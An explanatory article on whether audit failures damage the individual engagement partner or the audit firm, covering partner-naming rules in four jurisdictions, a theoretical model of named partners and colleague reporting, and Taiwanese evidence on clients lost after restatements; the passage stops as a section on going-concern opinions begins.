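# Individual partner reputation versus audit firm reputation, and what it implies for AI evaluators

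## Who signs an audit report and how lost reputation is measured

In a company audit, outside accountants examine the company's accounts. They check a sample of the figures against contracts, bank records and stock counts, question the managers' estimates, and publish an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company's finances. In the United Kingdom, section 495 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires the auditor to address that report to the company's members, which for most companies means the shareholders. Most shareholders can't inspect the books themselves, so they rely on the opinion. But the company pays for the audit and can hire a different auditor the next year.

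An audit failure is an audit that approved accounts later shown to be materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to an investor. Researchers often identify failures through restatements, which are a company's formal corrections of accounts it has already published, or through a regulator's findings of misconduct. Studies that use restatements will not identify quite the same failures as studies that use regulators' findings.

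The usual explanation for why an auditor would displease a paying client is concern for reputation. One argument for publishing auditors' names, quoted in Accounting Today's *SEC Approves PCAOB Rules on Disclosing Engagement Partner Name*, called auditing "a profession built on reputation". An audit has a person in charge and a firm behind that person, and a failure might damage the reputation of either or both. China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States all publish the person's name, so researchers there can follow what happens to individuals as well as to firms. People who test AI systems now publish findings that others rely on, and nobody has settled whether a wrong finding harms the researcher or only the employer.

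### The partner and the firm

The engagement partner is the audit firm partner who leads a client's audit and is responsible for the audit opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, used much the same definition in its *Inspection of PricewaterhouseCoopers, Taiwan* (2017), which counted people with "primary responsibility" for an audit as lead partners. The partner judges where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, directs staff to check those areas, reviews what they find, argues with the finance director over doubtful figures and decides which opinion to give. Most partners lead several audits at once.

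The firm supplies nearly everything else. Its junior staff work most of the hours, using its methods and software, and a second partner usually reviews the file before the opinion goes out. An application form from Taipei City Government (2024) lists much of what a firm supplies. A Taiwanese firm that wants to audit public companies must submit a roster of its audit assistants with their qualifications, a written system of quality management, proof of its accountants' experience and training, and a declaration that none of its accountants is serving a suspension. An incorporated firm must also submit evidence of its capital and insurance. The form doesn't cover the firm's brand, which may be the most valuable thing a large firm gives its partners.

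*The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices* (2025) reported that audit quality was higher where partners had more opportunity to share industry knowledge with colleagues. This may be because good offices attract more specialists, not because sharing improves audits. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that an audit's quality depends on one person alone.

There is also evidence that individual partners influence audit quality. Jiang, He and Wang cite a series of international studies that consistently find this influence by giving each partner a "fixed effect", a separate statistical term for whatever is constant about that partner across audits. The studies don't establish which traits are responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that personal wealth is one, because they think a wealthier partner has more reason to take care and that wealth is a sign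 of competence.

### What a reputational bond is

A contractor's bond is money that the contractor deposits and forfeits if the work is bad. An auditor's reputational bond is the future income that the auditor would lose if poor work came to light. It deters poor work more strongly when more income is at stake and exposure is more likely. A partner who expects to retire soon has little future income left to lose, while a firm may expect decades of it.

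It therefore matters whose reputation is at stake. If clients hire the partner and would follow her to another firm, a failure harms her directly, and publishing her name increases the harm because strangers can then connect the failure with her. If clients instead hire the brand and take whichever partner they get, the firm bears the loss, and the partner feels it only as far as the firm passes it on through pay, promotion or dismissal. Publishing her name would then add little, and how well the firm polices its partners would matter more.

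The large US firms took a position close to the brand view when they opposed signatures by named partners. According to Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, the firms argued that partners already had a strong interest in their own reputations, supported by the firm's quality control, and that a signature would falsely suggest that one person was responsible for a team's work. The firms also feared lawsuits against the named partners, so they had an interest in making this argument. It can still be tested by looking at what partners and firms lose.

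### Three penalties that are easy to confuse

After a failure, clients may leave the partner, or investors may trust the partner's other audits less. This market penalty is what most people mean by lost reputation. The firm may also cut the partner's pay, take her off an important client or ask her to leave. This firm discipline is mostly private, so an outsider can see that her name no longer appears on a company's audit report but has to guess why. A regulator or court may also impose an official sanction, such as a fine, a suspension or a ban.

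Regulators can sanction individual accountants. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that, after a series of corporate scandals, Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission had punished 15 accountants, most of them from well-known firms including KPMG and Deloitte, with penalties ranging from verbal warnings to a two-year suspension. Caixin's *China Proposes Doubling Audit Fraud Fines* (2026) reports that draft amendments to China's accountants' law would raise the maximum fine from five times the illegal income to ten.

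During a two-year suspension an accountant cannot sign audit reports, so every client needs another signature, including clients who still think the accountant is excellent. A researcher who counts all those departures as lost reputation is counting the regulator's decision a second time. Excluding them all would understate the loss, because clients often first learn of a failure when the sanction is announced, and some would then have left even without the suspension. Careful studies separate the two effects by looking at what clients do between the news of the failure and the sanction, or by studying failures that led to no suspension.

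Under section 504 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, signing the audit report or being named in it exposes a partner to no civil liability that he or she would not have faced anyway. So if naming changes how UK partners behave, added civil liability is unlikely to be the reason, though the regulator's sanctions could be.

### Where the names appear

The four places publish auditors' names in different ways. In the table below, a signing auditor is an individual accountant whose name appears on the audit report.

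| Place | Start date | Name published | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Rule issued 7 July 1983 | Two signing auditors | On the audit report |
| China | Before the US rule of 2017; accountants' law in force since 1994 | Two signing auditors | On the audit report |
| United Kingdom | 6 April 2008 | The engagement partner, under the title "senior statutory auditor" | On the audit report and its published copies |
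| United States | Audit reports issued on or after 31 January 2017 | The engagement partner | On Form AP, in an online database; on the report only if the firm chooses |

Taiwan's two-signature rule is the oldest with a firm date. *The Effect of the Dual-Signature Requirement on Audit Quality* (2020) dates it to 1983. The rule required at least two practising accountants from the same joint firm to audit and certify a public company's reports, and the firm needed at least three accountants and nine assistants. The Judicial Yuan, Taiwan's highest judicial body, upheld the rule against a constitutional challenge in *J. Y. Interpretation No.222* (1988), holding that it was necessary to protect investors. To certify a report, an accountant writes an opinion and signs or seals it, under article 4 of the accountants' act, which the Office of the President published as *會計師法* (2007).

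The year China began requiring names on audit reports is less certain. Caixin dates the start of the accountants' law to 1994, and IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, says that only certified accountants may sign a statutory audit report there, but neither fact establishes that year. Cunningham and colleagues list China among the countries that required identification before the United States did.

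United Kingdom law used to require only the firm's name on a firm's audit report. The *Companies Act 2006* added the partner's personal signature, a requirement that came from a European directive of 2006, according to the Act's official explanatory note. A company that publishes the report without the partner's name commits an offence, unless it has resolved, on reasonable grounds, that naming the partner would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation and has notified the government.

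US partners still sign in the firm's name. After long argument over liability, the PCAOB compromised by requiring firms to name the partner on a separate form. The firm normally has 35 days to file it after the audit report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, according to the PCAOB's *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants*. The SEC says the rule covers audits of all companies that issue securities to the public, but not audits of brokers and dealers. Each partner has an identification number. Partners who change firms get a new number, but later forms must also show the old one, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB approves rule for naming audit engagement partner* (2015). Readers need this link to trace a partner's record across firms and tell whether the partner keeps the same reputation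 after a move.

### How researchers measure the loss

The most direct measure is the fraction of a partner's existing clients who have a different auditor a year or two after the failure. But clients leave for many reasons. Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup*, a data vendor's count for the United States in 2025, shows Deloitte with 42 new clients and 28 departures, and KPMG with 42 and 22. Those 50 departures can't all be treated as judgments about audit quality. Baker Tilly had 66 more arrivals than departures, but 63 of its new engagements were former clients of Moss Adams, with which it had merged. One small Nigerian firm took on 18 clients from another that was no longer registered with the PCAOB. An unregistered firm may not audit US public companies, so those clients had to move whatever they thought of its work. Departures from individual partners are also hard to interpret because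 many countries force a partner off a client after a fixed number of years.

A partner may keep every existing client and still suffer, because changing auditor is a nuisance and can look suspicious. The damage then appears in new clients won. Partner market share combines losses and gains in one figure:

partner market share = total size of the partner's clients ÷ total size of all audited clients in the market

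"Size" usually means the clients' assets or the fees they pay. Because of the weighting, losing one bank counts for more than losing five small manufacturers. The share can also fall when a client shrinks, even if no client leaves.

Investors react faster. When news of a failure breaks, researchers track the share prices of the same partner's other clients over the next few days and subtract the change expected from the wider market's movement. Any remaining drop suggests that investors now doubt those accounts too. Harm from one failed audit that reaches the partner's other clients or colleagues is called a spillover. The test works only if investors can find out who the partner is, and it provides better evidence about trust in the accounts than about the partner's income.

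Two more measures concern the partner's career. Removal from an audit means that the client stays with the firm but another partner takes over. Either the client or the firm may have decided on the change, and the public record rarely shows which. Departure from the profession usually means that the partner's name stops appearing on any public company's audit. The partner could have left in disgrace, but could equally have retired, been promoted into management, or moved to private clients whose audits fall outside the data.

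### Separating the partner from the firm

In a hypothetical case, one of a partner's audits fails, and three of her ten clients leave within a year. Her colleagues at the same firm, who had nothing to do with the failed audit, lose one client in ten over the same year.

Her colleagues also lost one client in ten, and whatever caused that presumably explains about one of her three departures. The other two clients in ten are the estimate of what she lost because of her own reputation. The colleagues' loss shows damage to the firm's reputation only if partners there normally lose fewer than one client in ten a year. To find out, a researcher needs the same figures for earlier years, or for firms that had no failure. Comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one is called difference-in-differences, and it assumes that the two groups would have changed alike had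 nothing happened.

Where the three clients went also matters, because the firm has lost none of them if they moved to the partner's colleagues.

Ten clients are a very small sample, and the first of two large obstacles is that few failures become public. If each client has an independent one-in-ten chance of leaving in an ordinary year, about 7 partners in every 100 will lose three or more of their ten clients by luck alone. Departures from one disgraced partner are therefore almost no evidence of lost reputation. Twenty such partners losing 60 of their 200 clients, when luck would account for about 20, would be convincing, but a country may need years to produce that many cases. Taiwan's round of penalties after several scandals reached only 15 accountants. Detected failures may also differ from undetected ones.

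The other obstacle is that companies are not randomly assigned to audit partners. Clients choose auditors, auditors turn clients away, and the firm decides which partner audits each client. *Auditors are Known by the Companies They Keep*, a study centred on the investment industry, found that a client's record of misconduct was about half as important as its size in explaining who audited it. Auditors who had accepted clients with bad records also tended to see more misconduct among their clients later, even after the researchers accounted for each client's own record and characteristics.

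Something similar probably happens inside firms. If the partner in the example specialises in troubled companies, and three in ten such companies change auditors in any year, her extra departures would reflect the kind of client she takes, and the failure might not have driven any clients away. The bias can also hide a real penalty. If a firm gives its most difficult clients to its best partners, failures will cluster among good partners, whose remaining clients know how good they are and stay.

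Researchers respond by comparing clients of similar size, industry and financial health, or by following the same partner from before the failure to after it. Both methods help, but neither accounts for what a firm privately knows about a partner or how it acts on that knowledge once a failure is public. For example, the firm may quietly move the partner's safest clients to someone else before they can complain.

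## Why naming a partner can raise care and weaken monitoring by colleagues

Much of what a firm privately knows about a partner comes from other partners, who review her files or take over her clients. Publishing her name encourages her to be careful, but it may also give those colleagues less reason to report her when she isn't, and audit quality could then fall.

Basu and Shekhar (2017) set out this argument mathematically in *What's in a Name?*, a working paper that shares its main title with Cunningham and colleagues' study of US data. They did most of the research while Basu was a fellow at the PCAOB, shortly before the US naming rule took effect. They begin with a toy model that includes nothing specific to auditing and can be worked through by hand.

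### The incentive to do good work

A firm has two workers and two jobs. One job is for a customer who cannot see how carefully anyone works. The other pays a fixed amount no matter who does it. Some workers are conscientious and always do good work, while the rest are strategic and do whatever pays best. Each worker knows her own type, but the customer knows only the probability p that each worker is conscientious.

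In the first period, the firm picks a worker at random for the customer's job. Good work takes effort c and always succeeds, while bad work takes no effort and fails half the time. Everyone sees whether the job succeeded. The worker then either stays on the customer's job or swaps with her colleague, with equal probability, and the customer pays in advance for the second period.

That payment equals the reputation of the worker on the job, which is the probability the customer assigns to that worker being conscientious. The worker on the job keeps a share α of the payment, more than half, and the other worker gets the rest. Only second-period income counts. The two workers also share the pay from the fixed-pay job, but reputation doesn't affect that pay, so it drops out of every comparison below.

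Suppose the customer expects even strategic workers to do good work in the first period. The customer then learns nothing from a success, so the worker's reputation stays at p. A failure proves that the worker is strategic, because a conscientious worker never fails.

If the customer doesn't know the workers' names, they share a reputation. After a failure there is an even chance that the culprit is still on the job, with a true reputation of zero, and an even chance that her blameless colleague has replaced her. The customer therefore cuts the fee from p to p/2. On average the culprit receives half of whatever the fee is, since she gets α of it if she stays and 1 − α if she moves. The failure costs her p/4. Bad work fails half the time, so its expected cost to her is p/8, and good work is worth the effort if

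p/8 ≥ c, or p ≥ 8c.

If the customer knows the names, a failure cuts the fee all the way to zero when the culprit stays on the job, and she loses αp. When she moves, her colleague earns the full fee and she loses nothing. She stays half the time and bad work fails half the time, so the condition for good work becomes

αp/4 ≥ c, or p ≥ 4c/α.

With c = 0.05 and α = 0.8, the minimum p is 0.40 under shared reputation and 0.25 under individual reputation. Suppose customers believe that 30% of workers are conscientious (p = 0.30). A strategic worker who does bad work saves 0.05 in effort. On average, she loses 0.0375 if the customer doesn't know her name and 0.06 if the customer does, so only the named worker has a reason to take care. Both conditions require a minimum p because a worker whom customers already distrust earns too little from her reputation to make protecting it worthwhile.

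The effect of naming also depends heavily on how the firm divides its fees. As the worker's share α falls towards one half, the threshold with names rises towards 0.40, where naming makes no difference. If the worker keeps the whole fee, the threshold falls to 0.20. Naming should therefore matter least in partnerships that pool their income.

### The incentive to report a colleague

Basu and Shekhar then let one worker report the other. They also change the odds so that good work succeeds only half the time and bad work always fails, which means a failure now suggests bad work but doesn't prove it.

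Whoever takes over the customer's job learns what the previous worker did, much as a new audit partner can read her predecessor's files. The new worker can then start an investigation, which always finds the truth, at a cost m that stands for the time and unpleasantness of accusing a colleague. Basu and Shekhar cite Reuben and Stephenson (2013), who found that groups often shun members who report on them. The firm dismisses a guilty worker and hires a replacement with reputation p. It also dismisses anyone who makes a false accusation.

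Suppose the job has failed and the new worker discovers that his predecessor did bad work. If the customer knows the workers' names, she can see that a different person is now on the job and pays the new worker according to his own reputation, p. The new worker earns αp if he keeps quiet and αp − m if he reports, so he never reports, however small m is.

Under shared reputation his silence costs him something. The customer sees a failure and no dismissal. The cause may have been bad luck, but it may also be that the same worker did bad work and is still there, since nobody reports herself. Let q be the probability that a strategic worker does good work in the first period. If the customer expects a new worker to report any bad work he finds, the reputation of whoever is on the job falls from p to

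P′ = (p/2)(1 + p + (1 − p)q).

A failure with no dismissal happens half the time, whatever p and q are. The probability that a conscientious worker failed by bad luck and stayed on the job is p/4. The probability that a conscientious newcomer took over from someone who had done good work and failed is p(p + (1 − p)q)/4. Adding these two probabilities and dividing by one half gives P′.

A dismissal tells the customer that the job has changed hands, which restores the reputation to p. The new worker gains α(p − P′) from reporting, so reporting can be an equilibrium, a pattern from which nobody gains by departing, if

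αp(1 − p)(1 − q)/2 ≥ m.

With p = q = 0.5 and α = 0.8, P′ is 0.4375. Reporting restores 0.0625 of reputation, of which the worker's share is 0.05. He will report if the burden of doing so is 0.05 or less. This limit shrinks to zero as q approaches 1, because a customer who expects good work from everyone doesn't blame anyone for a failure, so the newcomer has no suspicion to remove by reporting.

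The conclusion that colleagues never report a named partner depends on the other job's pay being fixed. In a later version of *What's in a Name?* (2021), each partner also receives a share of fees that depend on the other partner's reputation. If colleagues report only some of the time, investors remain suspicious of a partner who has kept her job after a failure, and her lower reputation costs her colleagues money. Colleagues can then still report occasionally when partners are named, provided that the burden of reporting is small enough. If reporting is no burden, colleagues report with or without names, and naming always produces better audits.

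### Which audits suffer

In Basu and Shekhar's full model, a partner does bad work by giving in to a client. She finds a problem, and the client threatens to make her life difficult unless she approves the accounts. Some partners never give in, while others weigh the threat against the damage to their reputations and the risk that the next partner on the audit will report them.

Basu and Shekhar show that naming can make these flexible partners give in more often, and that the damage is most likely among medium-sized clients. A very large client has so much to lose from a bad opinion that it will apply enough pressure to succeed whether or not the partner is named. A small client applies so little pressure that flexible partners behave almost like rigid ones, and getting one dismissed would hardly change what investors think. With a medium-sized client, fear of being reported by a colleague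 can determine whether the partner gives in. The result also requires that dismissal hurts the partner, that partners earn most of their income from their own audits, and that reporting a colleague is neither very easy nor very hard. Basu and Shekhar don't estimate how many real firms meet these conditions.

A partner who takes over an audit can expose a wrong opinion only after investors have relied on it. The engagement quality reviewer, a second partner who checks the file before the opinion is issued, can stop it from going out. In the 2017 paper, Basu and Shekhar find that this reviewer also gains less from reporting when names are public. If names are hidden, investors who see a correct opinion give whoever is on the audit some credit for honesty, which raises the fees that the reviewer shares. If names are public, investors can see that a new partner has arrived, and they give her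 no credit for a correction that someone else forced. The reviewer still has some reason to report, so naming weakens this check but doesn't remove it.

Limited time could also weaken monitoring by colleagues, even if nobody ever reported anyone. An hour on her own audit helps a named partner's reputation more than an hour looking for a colleague's mistakes. If she already spends most of her time on her own audits, another hour on them may prevent fewer errors than she would have caught by checking a colleague's work.

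Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. Basu and Shekhar cite Blay and colleagues (2014), who found no improvement in audit quality after the Netherlands began naming partners. Basu and Shekhar also interpret UK data from John and colleagues (2017) as evidence that naming partners weakens monitoring by their colleagues.

### The firm's investment in quality control

Lee and Levine (2020) give a similar warning in *Audit partner identification and audit quality*. In their model, filing Form AP affects the chance that clients learn about a partner's past performance, which gives the partner more reason to do a good audit for any given level of internal quality control. But the partners decide jointly how much quality control the firm should have, and naming can reduce how much they are willing to spend on it. Presumably, a partner who fears for her own name needs less supervision,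 and her failures do less harm to the other partners. Audits get worse if quality control deteriorates by more than individual effort improves. Whether naming helps in the model depends critically on the level of outside oversight.

The two models differ in what goes wrong inside the firm. In an earlier draft of Lee and Levine's paper, as Basu and Shekhar describe it, the firm commits to a level of monitoring at the start. In Basu and Shekhar's model, a colleague decides whether to speak up after he has found the problem, and outsiders can't tell if he stayed silent. A bigger budget would fix the failure Lee and Levine describe, but it would do much less about a reviewer who has seen the problem and prefers not to mention it.

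Basu and Shekhar credit Tirole (1996) with the first formal model of shared reputation. Tirole examined how a firm can expel a member and how clients can refuse to deal with one, which roughly correspond to firm discipline and the market penalty. He did not compare shared with individual reputation, but his distinction helps to explain the toy model, in which a colleague gets a wrongdoer expelled only because customers would otherwise pay the colleague less too. This mechanism works only if innocent colleagues suffer for one person's failure. Researchers can check whether they do in China, where scandals have disgraced whole firms.

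Many microfinance institutions use a similar group penalty. They make small loans to groups of poor borrowers who are all liable if one fails to repay, so the members monitor one another. The lender imposes this penalty deliberately, while in an audit firm it arises because outsiders can't tell the partners apart.

Basu and Shekhar cite later theoretical work by Neeman, Oery and Yu, who found that a shared brand can give its members a stronger incentive to invest in quality than separate brands do. The toy model's first result, that naming makes good work easier to sustain, therefore doesn't hold in every model of reputation.

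### Proposed remedies

Outside inspection gives a reviewer reason to object to a bad audit even if his own reputation is safe, because he knows the regulator may reopen the file. A regulator could also reward colleagues who report. Basu and Shekhar calculate that when partners are named, the reward must make up for everything a colleague loses by reporting. Without names, a smaller reward can be enough, at least where investors expect flexible partners to give in. The firm's leaders have little reason to pay the reward themselves. If investors already expect honest audits from everyone, paying it does not improve the firm's reputation.

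Higher fees give the partner who leads the audit a stronger incentive to do good work, because they raise the income that a good reputation brings. In the toy model, doubling the customer's fee halves both thresholds for good work. It doesn't give a named partner's successor more reason to report her, because he earns the same larger fee whether or not he speaks. Higher fees therefore compensate for lost monitoring without restoring it, although they do strengthen the incentives of a quality reviewer who shares the fee. In the UK, fees and audit quality both rose after partners began signing, which is consistent with higher fees improving incentives but also with partners simply doing more work. For the United States, Basu and Shekhar note that Cunningham and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of higher fees.

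The firm could also fine a partner who gave in and pay the money to the colleague who reported her. It needs his help to fine her, because only he has seen the evidence. This scheme works in a model where investigations are always accurate, but real ones are sometimes wrong, and a reward might tempt a colleague to present an honest disagreement as misconduct.

A related proposal would pay partners more for the audits they lead and review, and less from the firm's general pool. Some large firms now pay partners mainly by seniority, and others mainly by the business each partner brings in. One weakness of the proposal is that a reviewer who earns a share of a client's fee also loses money if an unwelcome opinion drives the client away. Nanyang Technological University (2026) summarises a study of audit firms that instead shifted partners' incentives from short-term financial rewards towards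 long-term quality, and concludes that firms can reform themselves in this way if regulators keep up their scrutiny.

### How large a personal bond might be

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a partner expects to earn 500,000 at the end of each year for the next ten years. Discounted at 5% a year, that income is worth

500,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 3.86 million today.

If a public failure would cost her a fifth of it, she stands to lose about 772,000. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost to her of a bad audit is about 77,000. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the chance of exposure at 10%.

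| Invented case | Income at risk, in today's money | Loss if exposed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years left, immediate exposure | 3.86 million | 772,000 | 77,000 |
| Two years left, immediate exposure | 930,000 | 186,000 | 19,000 |
| Ten years left, exposure after five | 1.70 million | 339,000 | 34,000 |
| Ten years left, firm makes up half the loss | 3.86 million | 386,000 | 39,000 |

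If approving doubtful accounts would keep a client worth 100,000 to her, even the largest of these expected reputational costs is too small to stop her. The chance of exposure would have to reach about 13% for the expected cost to match the client's value. She might still refuse because of her conscience or the risk of fines and lawsuits.

Basu and Shekhar assume that failures surface at once, and they argue that their comparison between named and unnamed partners would still hold with a lag. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but in the example the delay cuts the amount at stake by more than half, because she has already collected five years of income by the time anyone finds out.

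### Conditions for a personal bond

A personal reputational bond gives someone a strong reason to do careful work only if five conditions hold.

1. Failures come to light. If the chance of exposure in the invented example were 1% instead of 10%, the expected cost would drop from 77,000 to under 8,000.

2. Outsiders can trace the failure to a person. A published name makes this possible, but the name may be the wrong one. In UT News' *Name disclosure in audits is not a good idea but needed* (2015), an opinion writer raised the same objection as the large US firms, that an audit is a team's work. If a specialist made the mistake, the partner's lost income punishes someone who may have had little chance of preventing it.

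3. Buyers or employers can choose by person. Honigsberg (2019), in *The Case for Individual Audit Partner Accountability*, argues that regulators, lawsuits and the reputations of firms are all too weak, and that a market in individual partners' names offers the best chance of improvement. But such a market rewards careful work only if the people choosing want it. Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners who give adverse internal control* describes research in which US partners suffered after reporting that a client's internal checks on its accounts were inadequate. Those opinions were useful to investors and probably didn't reflect poor audits. The client's displeasure seems to have cost the partners more than their candour earned them.

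4. The person has future income to lose. Near retirement, when little is left, shared reputation may help. Bar-Isaac (2007), as Basu and Shekhar describe his model, argued that people work for their own reputations when young and for the firm's when old. Existing wealth, which He, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Partner wealth and audit quality*, link to better audits, is at risk from lawsuits more than from lost clients.

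5. The organisation does not absorb the loss. A firm that keeps paying a disgraced partner as before leaves her with little to fear from clients. Firms can also add penalties of their own, and Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, found that US firms changed partners after restatements even before names were public. A firm's power over careers can also work against good partners. In the model of Deng, Kim and Ye, in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, publishing names lets other employers see who is talented, so a firm may assign partners to less suitable clients to hold back their careers. Audit quality suffers, and a partner with worse prospects has less income to protect.

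## Taiwan, where two partners sign each report

In Taiwan, unlike in the United Kingdom and the United States, investors see a second accountant's name beside the engagement partner's. Tseng (2014) explains in *Study of Auditor Reputation under the Dual Attestation System in Taiwan* that the engagement partner usually organises the audit and the second signer, called the concurring partner, reviews it. If the audit fails, both face the same criminal and administrative liability.

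In Basu and Shekhar's model, a reviewer gains less from objecting once investors know who led the audit. But in Taiwan the concurring partner also signs the opinion, so she has more to lose by letting a bad one through. In 2010, representatives of Taiwan's accountancy profession argued that a partner who only reviews an audit shouldn't carry the same liability as the partner who ran it. Tseng adds that a Taiwanese auditing standard also requires a review by a third partner who had no part in the audit, which may make the concurring partner less necessary.

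Researchers use the position of the signatures to infer which partner led each audit. Practitioners told Tseng that the engagement partner's name often appears on the left or at the top. Researchers follow partners from year to year using the Taiwan Economic Journal's database, which lists the two signers separately, and Tseng treats the first as the engagement partner. If partners do not always sign in that order, the two roles will look more alike in the data than they are.

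### What investors infer from a partner's name

Aobdia, Lin and Petacchi (2015), in *Capital market consequences of audit partner quality*, asked whether investors learn anything from a partner's name beyond what they learn from the firm's. They compared the clients of higher-quality and lower-quality partners. Any score of partner quality must be based on the clients' accounts or later outcomes, so it partly measures the clients themselves.

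When companies with higher-quality partners reported unexpected profits or losses, their share prices moved more. Accountants call the size of this response the earnings response coefficient. If two companies each report a profit 10% above what investors expected, and the first company's share price rises by 3% while the second's rises by 2%, investors presumably trust the first company's figures more. Aobdia, Lin and Petacchi also found that share prices rose when a company replaced a lower-quality partner with a higher-quality one. Companies with higher-quality partners sold their first public shares at a smaller discount and borrowed on better terms.

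Investors learn the partner's name from the annual report, along with everything else in it. *The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure* treats this as a fundamental problem for the earnings result, because it is hard to separate the effect of the name from that of the rest of the report. The partner replacements are better evidence because they allow a comparison of the same company before and after the change. But a company that appoints a better partner may also be improving its accounting in other ways.

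If investors value good partners, companies have a financial reason to avoid a partner with a bad record. Avoiding that partner makes sense only if the record helps predict how the next audit will go.

### Whether one bad audit predicts another

Chi, Lisic and colleagues tested this in *Information in Financial Statement Misstatements at the Engagement Partner Level* (2018), using Taiwanese companies outside the financial sector from 1996 to 2010. They measured audit failure by misstatements in companies' annual accounts, which became public if the company later restated the accounts. They followed only the engagement partner, partly because Chin and Chi (2009) had found that this partner's industry experience affected audit quality more than the concurring partner's.

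Chi and colleagues found that a company was more likely to misstate its accounts if another client of the same partner had done so the year before. They left out any company that had misstated its own accounts in the previous three years, so that repeated misstatements by the same company couldn't produce this result. The sample contained 13,505 company-years, each covering one company for one year, and every partner in it had at least three clients. About 1% of the company-years contained a misstatement.

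The size of the increase is unclear. Chi and colleagues report a 13.28% increase in probability, which is hard to reconcile with their coefficient of 0.56. That coefficient multiplies the odds by e^0.56, or about 1.75, and for such a rare event a 75% rise in the odds is almost a 75% rise in the probability. Even this larger increase would raise the risk only from about 1 in 100 to a little under 2 in 100.

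They also checked whether careless firms, rather than careless partners, could explain the pattern. A misstatement by another of the audit firm's clients the year before did not predict a new one at the company being audited. This is a weak control, though, because a large firm will nearly always have such a client, and 79% of the company-years had an audit firm with at least one. A stricter test would have compared partners only with colleagues at the same firm, but the draft's models account for differences between industries, not between individual audit firms.

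Clients can't react to a misstatement until it becomes public, so a separate test used restatements that were already public. A restatement by one of the partner's other clients in the past two or three years predicted a new misstatement. The firm's record of restatements was a weaker predictor, with less statistical confidence. A restatement in the past year alone did not predict a new misstatement, which suggests that outsiders need several years of a partner's history for her name to be very useful.

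A bad audit was less likely to lead to another if the partner had more than 12 years' experience, which was the average, or if the concurring partner had led no audits that ended in a restatement the year before. The second result would support Taiwan's two-signature rule, but it disappears when the researchers judge the concurring partner by misstatements instead of restatements.

*Engagement Partner Visibility, Fee Pressure, and the Effect on Audit Quality*, a 2017 conference paper, found that some Taiwanese partners had persistently poor audits even when it compared clients with similar observable risks and no recent restatement. A partner's mix of clients therefore doesn't fully explain a bad record.

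### Who takes the clients away

Chi and colleagues looked for changes of engagement partner in 12,174 company-years to find out whether partners lost clients. They left out changes that rotation rules required, changes where the partner returned within two years, and cases where the signers only swapped places. They also left out companies that restated their accounts that year or changed audit firm.

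About 13% of the remaining company-years had a new engagement partner. A change was more likely if the outgoing partner had another client that had restated its accounts in the previous two or three years. Incoming partners were less likely to have had such a client.

Every client in this test stayed with its audit firm, so the result isn't due to clients leaving a disgraced firm. Chi and colleagues conclude that clients use the published names when choosing partners, but the test can't establish this because, as they acknowledge, firms may take clients away from partners whose audits have failed. In the United States, Aobdia and Petacchi found partner changes even at clients that had not restated their accounts and might not have known about their partner's failures elsewhere. Firms presumably initiated some of these changes.

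Chi and colleagues also tracked how many audits each partner led or reviewed. The table shows their estimates for each restatement among a partner's clients in the previous three years, compared with otherwise similar partners.

| Horizon | Clients as engagement partner | Audits as concurring partner, holding the change in clients constant | Disappearance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.76 fewer | 0.20 fewer | No clear difference |
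| Three years | 3.05 fewer | 0.47 fewer | No clear difference |
| Five years | 3.19 fewer | 0.44 fewer, with weaker statistical support | Odds about 35% higher |

Partners had lost about three clients after three years and had not won them back after five. These counts include only partners still in the data at the end of each period, so they exclude anyone who had lost every client. Chi and colleagues suggest that official sanctions or dismissal by the firm may explain why some partners dropped out of the data.

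The figure of three clients is rough. Chi and colleagues say they used negative binomial regression, which is designed for counts that are never negative and gives proportional changes. But a change in the number of clients can be negative, and they read the coefficient as a number of clients, as if the model were linear. They also don't adjust for how many clients each partner had at the start. A partner with twenty clients is more likely than a partner with four to have one restate, and she has more clients to lose for any reason.

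*The Consequences of Providing Lower Quality Audits at the Engagement Partner Level* (Chi, Lisic and colleagues, 2019) is the final version, published in the *Journal of International Accounting Research*. It extends the data to 2016 and covers 25,182 client-years, according to *Discussion of The Consequences of Providing Lower-Quality Audits at the Engagement Partner* (Panfilo and Mio, 2019). That is about four clients per partner in a given year, so a typical partner who lost three would lose most of her public record. Partners with recent restatements again lost clients, including clients that hadn't restated, and had trouble attracting new ones for five years. Some stopped serving clients altogether, and those who stayed moved into concurring roles. Concurring partners suffered similar consequences after poor audits.

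The move into concurring roles can be reconciled with the 2018 draft, in which partners with bad records lost those roles too, because the draft's estimates hold the loss of lead clients constant. Over five years, each lead client lost was associated with about 0.22 more concurring audits, so losing 3.19 lead clients would bring about 0.7 more. That exceeds the 0.44 that the partner lost for each restatement, so she would do slightly more reviewing than before. A client can ask for a different engagement partner, but the firm usually decides whose audits the old one will review, so the move looks more like firm discipline than a market penalty.

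The clients that remained with these partners were larger, more often publicly listed, and deeper in debt, with less stable cash flows. Chi and colleagues consider these clients riskier. But large listed companies also tend to pay higher fees, so a partner could lose several clients without losing a matching share of her income. *The Informativeness of Audit Partner Reputation*, a 2013 conference paper on Taiwan, did find that partners were more likely to lose market share after a client restated. Its question and method are so similar to Chi and colleagues' that it may be an early version of their work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

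Experience didn't protect partners from losing clients after a bad audit, even though experienced partners were less likely to repeat one. Whether clients or audit firms made the changes, they seem to have had trouble distinguishing isolated bad audits from recurring ones.

### Missed bankruptcies and false alarms

An auditor can also fail by not warning that a company is about to collapse. This warning is called a going-concern opinion, a statement in the audit report that the company may not be able to stay in business. Researchers call it a Type I error, or false alarm, when an auditor issues the warning and the company doesn't go bankrupt in the next year, and a Type II error, or missed bankruptcy, when the auditor doesn't issue it and the company does.

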